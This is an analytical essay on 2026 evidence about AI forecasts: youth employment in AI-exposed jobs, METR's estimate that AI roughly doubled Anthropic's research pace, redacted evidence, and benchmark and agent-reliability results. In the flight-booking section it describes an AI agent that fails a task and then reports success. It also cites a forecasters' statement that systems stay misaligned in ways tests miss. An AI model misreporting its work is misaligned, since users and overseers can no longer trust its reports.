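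Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that engineers will be comfortable. They promised a further essay on why individual careers may be difficult even if overall demand doesn't fall, and in his July keynote Narayanan predicted that future jobs would be "radically different". Supervising agents is also tiring, and the programmer Simon Willison reports being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

### Workers aged 20 to 29

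If companies respond to AI by hiring less, people who don't have a job yet are the most likely to suffer. Two large studies, one American and one French, have compared young people in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that language models could do or assist with.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. The French study, by the central bank (Banque de France) and the business school HEC Paris, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of about 6,000 firms. It used a language model to score how exposed more than 1,500 occupations are to AI.

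| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 |
| What the researchers counted | People employed | People hired on permanent contracts |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| More exposed occupations | −11% | −28.3% |
| Less exposed occupations | +10% | −7.5% |

The press reports the American result as a 19 percent gap. For every 100 young people working in each group of occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in the more exposed group by June 2026 and 110 in the less exposed group, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers hired fewer young workers but did not push more of them out, so the gap does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026)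 summarize their results under the title *No Widespread Displacement*.

The French figures look more dramatic because they count hires. Changes in hiring affect the number of people in work only slowly, and young people in France also left their jobs less often. Permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations ended 23 percent less often than before. With both changes, an occupation with 1,000 young workers that used to hire 100 and lose 100 each year would hire 72 and lose 77, shrinking by only half a percent a year. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that firms which use AI intensively had no significant fall in total employment relative to other firms.

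Permanent hires of young French software developers have fallen 42 percent since 2022, the largest drop among the groups the researchers singled out, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Hires of all kinds fell by 22 percent in the exposed occupations, so firms were not simply switching to temporary contracts. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires over a year.

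It is hard to show that AI caused any of this. When the first version of the American study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested that explanation. They found that young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap was still 18 points after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which counts against the Google economists' explanation.

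Education is a more serious problem for the study. When the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. With all their controls, it was 8 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The data are not enough to separate these explanations. Trends in the exposed and less exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT came out, especially during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

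The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task entirely or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but found no such pattern where they mostly collaborate. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. The French researchers have weaker evidence because they measured firms' use of AI only at the start of 2026, long after the gap in hiring had opened, and they do not claim to have shown a cause.

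Employers may also be hiring fewer young people for reasons unrelated to AI. This could explain part of the French result, since hires fell 7.5 percent even in the least exposed occupations. If a general slump reduced hires in the exposed occupations by the same amount, it accounts for about a quarter of their 28 percent drop. A general slump fits the American payroll data less well, because young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew.

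Together the studies give little support to the claim that AI is replacing workers in general, but they suggest that it has worsened the position of people trying to start a career in exposed occupations, at least in the United States and France. If AI does the routine jobs on which beginners used to learn, companies may also run short of experienced people in ten years. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, fears that AI "may be eliminating the way in" to such professions. Medical imaging is an odd example, since the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technicians than one would expect for its size, but the French figures for young developers fit well.

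### We Must Act Now

On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab at Stanford published *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and drive an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. They saw a risk of large-scale job losses and a chance of higher living standards. Their central demand was that economists, policymakers and technology leaders build the institutions "needed to steer AI in a direction that complements humans" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

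A month later the same laboratory reported finding no widespread displacement. This finding is consistent with the statement, because the study covers the years up to June 2026 and the statement is about the next ten years. But the payroll data cannot prove the forecast. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, cites an earlier version of the Stanford study and writes that the transformation "is already showing up in the employment statistics". Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are more careful and say that they have not estimated what AI caused.

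The statement combines a capability-focused forecast with a sociotechnical remedy. Its signatories call for steering, which would be pointless if capability alone decided what happens to workers, but they don't say who should do it. Görgen, an adviser at Brazil's industry ministry, objects that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a text that assigns no specific duty to anyone, including their own companies. The text also refers to "our economy" as if there were only one. Countries that sell office services abroad could lose the work to AI agents while the profits go to a few firms in the United States and China, and a retraining scheme in Washington would not help their workers.

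## AI research at the companies: is AI speeding up its own development?

An AI company can use AI to build its next model, and the fast half of *AI 2027* depends on this feedback loop. The predictions for 2025 that Kokotajlo's team graded could not test this loop. Better evidence arrived in autumn 2026, but it conflicts. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace of progress, and Google DeepMind found no significant increase.

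### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and counts of the code its teams produced.

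The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore estimates that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

The public could not have seen all of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The company had published a figure of 1.7 with a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

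The estimate also depends on METR's analytical choices, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied them. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons why this differs from the result for Anthropic's models alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

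All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark. A doubling in the pace of progress on checkable tasks could therefore mean a smaller gain in useful work. The gain could also be larger, since METR notes that the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changed in practice.

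Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. There is also reason to doubt the answers because programmers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

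In a February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

In October, AI mostly assisted with research at Anthropic rather than running it. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but the researchers METR interviewed saw "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

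### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. To get AI's contribution to the pace, start from the increase. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and 80 percent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. In general, if g is the new pace and s is AI's share of the increase, the pace with AI's contribution alone is

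A = 1 + s(g − 1)

This assumes that the effects of the causes add together. If they multiply, A is g^s, or 1.67, and the other causes supply a further factor of 1.14 (1.67 × 1.14 = 1.9). The AI Futures Project also arrived at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starting from METR's rounder statement that progress is about twice as fast. A pace of exactly 2 would give 1.8 by addition and 1.74 by multiplication, so 1.7 is a fair reading of METR's numbers by either method.

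The inputs matter much more than the method:

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 80% | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 80% | 2.6 |

Speeding up progress to 1.7 times its old pace would take a much larger increase in how fast staff work, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making staff work four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.75. If the relation is a power law, the exponent is about 0.4, since 4^0.4 is roughly 1.75. Progress at 1.7 times the old pace would then need staff who work about 3.7 times as fast. Staff who were 12 times as fast would speed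 up progress by a factor of about 2.7, far more than METR's central estimate. That estimate is therefore compatible with large gains for individual researchers, but probably not with the gains they reported.

### Whether AI caused the increase

The 80 percent is the weakest of METR's numbers. METR is confident that training computing power did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But it also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

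*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, has a good reply to this. OpenAI's models went through much the same change a year earlier. Their scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, so its acceleration might be the same improvement in training, about a year after OpenAI's.

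Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but OpenAI's also lasted, so this does little to show which of the two explanations is right. Each company's progress went from one fairly straight line to a steeper one, as would happen after a lasting improvement in method. If AI were driving the change, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, but one year of sparse data is too little to tell whether it is.

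METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and it may have good reasons for its estimate of 80 percent. Lifland and colleagues use an estimate of only 1.2 for AI's effect in May. If that is right, AI's contribution grew quickly over the summer, which a late improvement in training would not explain. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their finding can be true even if METR is right about training, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably by October, but an outsider has little reason to prefer a share of 80 percent to one of 50 percent.

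### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on 18 November, reports how AI agents performed on real tasks given to them by the company's researchers. In October the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so the staff evidently find it useful.

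Yet Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve, on a measure similar to METR's. A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour on each writing the instructions and checking the result, and redoes the failed tasks by hand. At a success rate of 23 percent, the work takes the researcher 28.1 hours instead of 30, a saving of only 1.9 hours. At 46 percent, it takes 21.2 hours, a saving of 8.8. Doubling the success rate therefore more than quadruples the time saved.

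On these assumptions, agents contribute almost nothing for a long time and then a lot within a few months, so a small measured effect at OpenAI is weak evidence that a large one won't come soon. The savings also depend heavily on checking. If each task needs an hour of instructions and checking, agents save less than four of the 30 hours at the 46 percent rate.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such records show that the forecasters' benchmarks are badly misleading. He calculated the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in real research. It is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that start from benchmark scores are around nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

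Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could explain. The OpenAI figures fit this explanation, because its agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours but reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes, so length cannot be the main reason they fail. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because nobody told it about a quirk of the company's software.

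Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This slow growth counts against the forecasts more than the gap itself does, because exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. Still, four months is a short period, and AI can speed up research substantially while remaining unreliable, as long as people can spot its failures with little effort.

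Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to computing power and investment in its organisation.

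Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The company had released newer models in the meantime, and he may have been using the term for any help AI gives its researchers. But his remark is hard to reconcile with the steady index in October, which deserves more weight.

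### The forecasters' dates

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR five days after the report, announcing in their subtitle that the "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all. The project's dates are easy to confuse because they refer to different milestones.

The April 2025 scenario put the *superhuman coder* in March 2027, but most of the people behind the forecast expected it later. The critique *comments on ai 2027* gives their medians as 2028, 2030 and 2033, and asks why the title used 2027. A team member replied that the forecasters with medians of 2028 and 2033 had not written the scenario, and that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each forecaster. A median can fall well after the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of slow outcomes.

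In December 2025 the AI Futures Project used the *automated coder*, a similar milestone at which AI can do all of a company's coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029, and about three months later the project reported that he had moved it earlier. By August 2026 he was giving even odds that a *superhuman AI researcher* would exist before 2029. This is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

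| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025, medians | Superhuman coder | 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2025, scenario | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026, whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
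| November 2026, whole team | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last milestone is close to strong AGI. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the forecasters now expect a system at least as capable before then.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in July they had found it behind. Computing power supplies about half of normal progress in the scenario, so an overall pace of 1.7 times normal means that algorithms are improving about 2.4 times as fast as before (the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7). That is still well short of the scenario's first milestone, a superhuman coder, which comes with a factor of 5.

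The team used several methods to estimate from the 1.7 figure when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The simplest extends the recent improvement in "research taste" in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, the project's simulation, gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when the team keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7 by November 2026. Also requiring a pace of 1.2 in May moves that date later.

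These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most rely on Anthropic's measurements or its employees' self-reports, and an error in either would shift several dates at once.

Another problem with the February date is that less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a pace of 1.7 or more by November. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. If METR's findings were ten times as likely (an invented number) when the pace is 1.7 or more than when it is slower, they would raise the probability of such a pace from 4 percent to only 29 percent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96)). The forecasters can answer that the model was wrong, and they list possible reasons, but then it is odd to trust the same model's account of what happens next.

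METR's team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt were also surprised. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. thezvi was not surprised, having already concluded from the companies' statements that the situation was grim.

### Shorter timelines or an intelligence explosion

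Kokotajlo and Lifland borrowed from Tom Davidson's early model of the feedback loop. Davidson separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's report: that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident in the first and moderately more confident in the second.

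He breaks the loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to think, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores apparently led to a large rise in useful work.

Limited computing power could hold back the second step, since researchers need it for their experiments. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace without such a bottleneck rules out the strictest versions of this objection, which he attributes to some economists. Milder versions could still be true. By Amdahl's law, work can reach 1.7 times the old pace as long as less than 59 percent of it stays at its old speed, so a limit at two or three times the old pace would not have shown up yet. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it is not confident,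 and its view changed several times during the assessment.

On the third step, Davidson notes that if AI did not cause the faster progress, something else must have made progress easier, perhaps better reinforcement learning. A sceptic who gives AI less credit for the first step therefore has to think that effort yields more progress in the third. But the third step could be strong for only a year or two, while a new training method still has easy gains left. Davidson himself thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

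### Who measures and who may redact

Outsiders cannot check METR's report, which is an unusual weakness for a scientific finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence it had seen, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

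Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason to keep the evidence from competitors, especially for anyone who fears the feedback loop, but it does not explain why a government office or a second evaluator should not read it in confidence. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

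A sociotechnical reader would also ask what depends on the number. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. By then it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

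Measurements of this kind are too imprecise to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one, but only the twofold speedup triggers Anthropic's commitments. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has crossed the doubling threshold.

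METR's independence also has limits. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the project, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work, and METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to step aside. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR points out that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

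None of this shows that the estimate is too high or too low. Anthropic had incentives in both directions. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a pace of 2 would hold the company to its promises. Outsiders can read more of the data behind OpenAI's and DeepMind's figures, but the companies' own staff collected it.

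METR measured only invention, the first of the four stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so the two could accept every number in the report without changing their forecast for hospitals. The report is harder to reconcile with the exception Narayanan made in July for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. A company whose AI supplies most of a near-doubling in its pace of research has at least begun to meet a weak definition of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan has not said what threshold would make this a discontinuity.

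### Results that would change minds

Anthropic's scores over the next year could show whether better training or AI's contribution to research explains the company's acceleration. If better training is the cause, the scores should keep rising at roughly the new rate. If AI is the cause, the rise should speed up again as each model does more of the work on the next. The AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later if AI's contribution is still around 1.7 in the autumn of 2027, even if models keep improving impressively. It should also lose confidence if OpenAI and DeepMind keep reporting small effects while using models as good as Anthropic's, because an acceleration at only one of three similar companies probably has a cause other than a feedback loop.

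A higher success rate on real, messy research tasks would be strong evidence against the view that change will be slow. If OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of its two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, judged by the same standard and with tasks no easier than before, the gap Naam describes between benchmarks and practice would have mostly closed. Highly significant work on model training without a person in charge, which METR did not find in October, would be even stronger evidence. So would a doubling of the pace at a second company, if outsiders could examine the data.

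These tests may get harder to run. Models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to show acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A deliberate slowdown would also flatten the trend, for reasons unrelated to whether AI is speeding up its own development. Records of discoveries avoid some of these problems, and companies have no right to redact the public ones. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR began looking for an acceleration in public data on new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

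## The forecasters' joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop on AI. Sayash Kapoor attended with Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic. They looked for predictions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and he, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented all their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

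This agreement makes both theories harder to test. If they predict the same things for the next few years, only an event that neither side expected could show which is right during that time, and one had happened by the end of 2026.

### The eleven points

The first five points are forecasts. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually, as industries hand it one task after another. If strong AGI did arrive within ten years, its effects would not be normal. Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon, meaning that AI will match or beat expert humans on every task in those benchmarks. AI may still fail at mundane jobs at the end of the decade, and strong AGI may not have arrived by then. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

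The sixth point is that nobody has solved alignment. The six forecasters expect AI systems to stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, and advise treating every system as possibly misaligned. The two teams still disagree about how well other safeguards would work on superhuman AI.

In the last five points, the six call for policies to keep AI from controlling critical systems, make developers more transparent, build expertise in government, help AI spread through the economy and prevent a secret "intelligence explosion" inside a company.

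Narayanan and Kapoor commit to more in the joint statement than they did in their essay. They accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Both claims could turn out false, though the first leaves some room for argument because Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They would probably not accept a company's announcement from the laboratory as proof.

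### Benchmark scores in 2026

The six thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate all the benchmarks that the leading companies were using in 2025, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They thought the same could happen to ARC-AGI (including its third version), a series of puzzle tests that people find easy.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1 percent. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports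 that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, and 99.9 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated yet. Human experts score about 90 percent in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and the best model scored 48.4 percent in February. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the same model scored 74.2 percent with tools. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks because the exam's answer key contains errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Someone who answered all 99 correctly would score only 84 percent, and a model could score higher only by matching errors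 in the key.

The saturation forecast therefore looks good, and even cautious for ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor never expected much to follow from saturation, because they think the benchmarks have poor construct validity. Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but its developers had been able to study the test's format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of similar games, Opus 5 only tied with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Scores also depend on the software around a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain without any change to the model.

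Kokotajlo's team agrees that high scores overstate how useful a model is, but thinks the gap is smaller. It considers some AI research benchmarks important evidence of how close companies are to automating that research.

### Booking a flight in 2029

The six used the request "book me a flight to Paris" to illustrate mundane failures. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book such a flight on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book London by accident. An AI agent might get lost on the page, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. Kokotajlo's team expects such flaws to disappear within ten years and perhaps within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

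This forecast is almost impossible to get wrong, because people who said only that failure wouldn't surprise them aren't wrong if AI succeeds. But there is now much better evidence on how reliable AI agents are.

In a study at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks and ran each task five times. One set simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, so it is fairly close to the Paris example. If p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

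(2p − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the user knows what to expect. A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the other set, while accuracy rose much more. Overall reliability also covers robustness and how well a model estimates its own chances of success. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a server that did not respond, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

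Narayanan also worked on the study, and its result fits his and Kapoor's theory. To guard against bias, the researchers fixed their list of metrics before running the experiments. Their formula for consistency may still make progress look slower than it is. If a model used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it half the time, its consistency score drops from 1 to 0, although it has become more useful. The airline set also has only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

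In *New Paper*, their February announcement of the first results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 percent in three years, in early 2029. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last, so moving from 99 to 99.9 percent would be about as hard as moving from 90 to 99. They would want accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before trusting an agent to work alone where mistakes are costly.

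Newer models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate vision test, no model answered more than 27.5 percent of the counting questions correctly.

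Models should fail less often on ordinary questions than on those in Humanity's First Exam, because Kelly and colleagues, who wrote the questions in May and June, kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong. But each exam question needs only one answer, while booking a flight takes many steps. If a booking took 20 steps and an agent got each one right 98 percent of the time, it would finish without a mistake in only 67 percent of attempts, though a good agent would notice and correct some of its errors.

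*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer work, using 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

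That is hard to reconcile with the view that reliability barely improves, because an agent must get many things right in a row to finish a long project. If serious errors happen at random and a single one ruins a project, the chance of finishing is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of serious errors per project. A success rate of 2.5 percent then implies 3.7 errors per project and a rate of 41.3 percent implies 0.9, so errors fell about fourfold in 13 months. Two more falls of the same size at the same pace would bring the success rate to about 95 percent by early 2029. This is a rough guide at best, since some work fails because it is poor throughout rather than because of a single error. Even then, one project in 20 would still fail, a rate that would be unacceptable in some jobs, such as a travel agent's.

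Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require talking to a client. Every brief came from the freelancer who had done the work, so it already contained what the agent needed to know. The index therefore measures little of the "decide" layer of work that Narayanan and Kapoor think will keep software engineers employed. Booking a flight also involves this layer if the traveller hasn't mentioned a preference, such as avoiding early departures.

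### New science, three years early

The six expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and that AI "will not be able to independently discover new science". The second prediction failed within a year. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and far more famous proofs followed in the autumn.

On any ordinary reading, the forecast was wrong. The six forecasters made no exception for mathematics, and Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. One could still defend the forecast by arguing that mathematics isn't science, or that a model isn't independent if people choose its problems. Experimental science does require laboratories and patience, and in August Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

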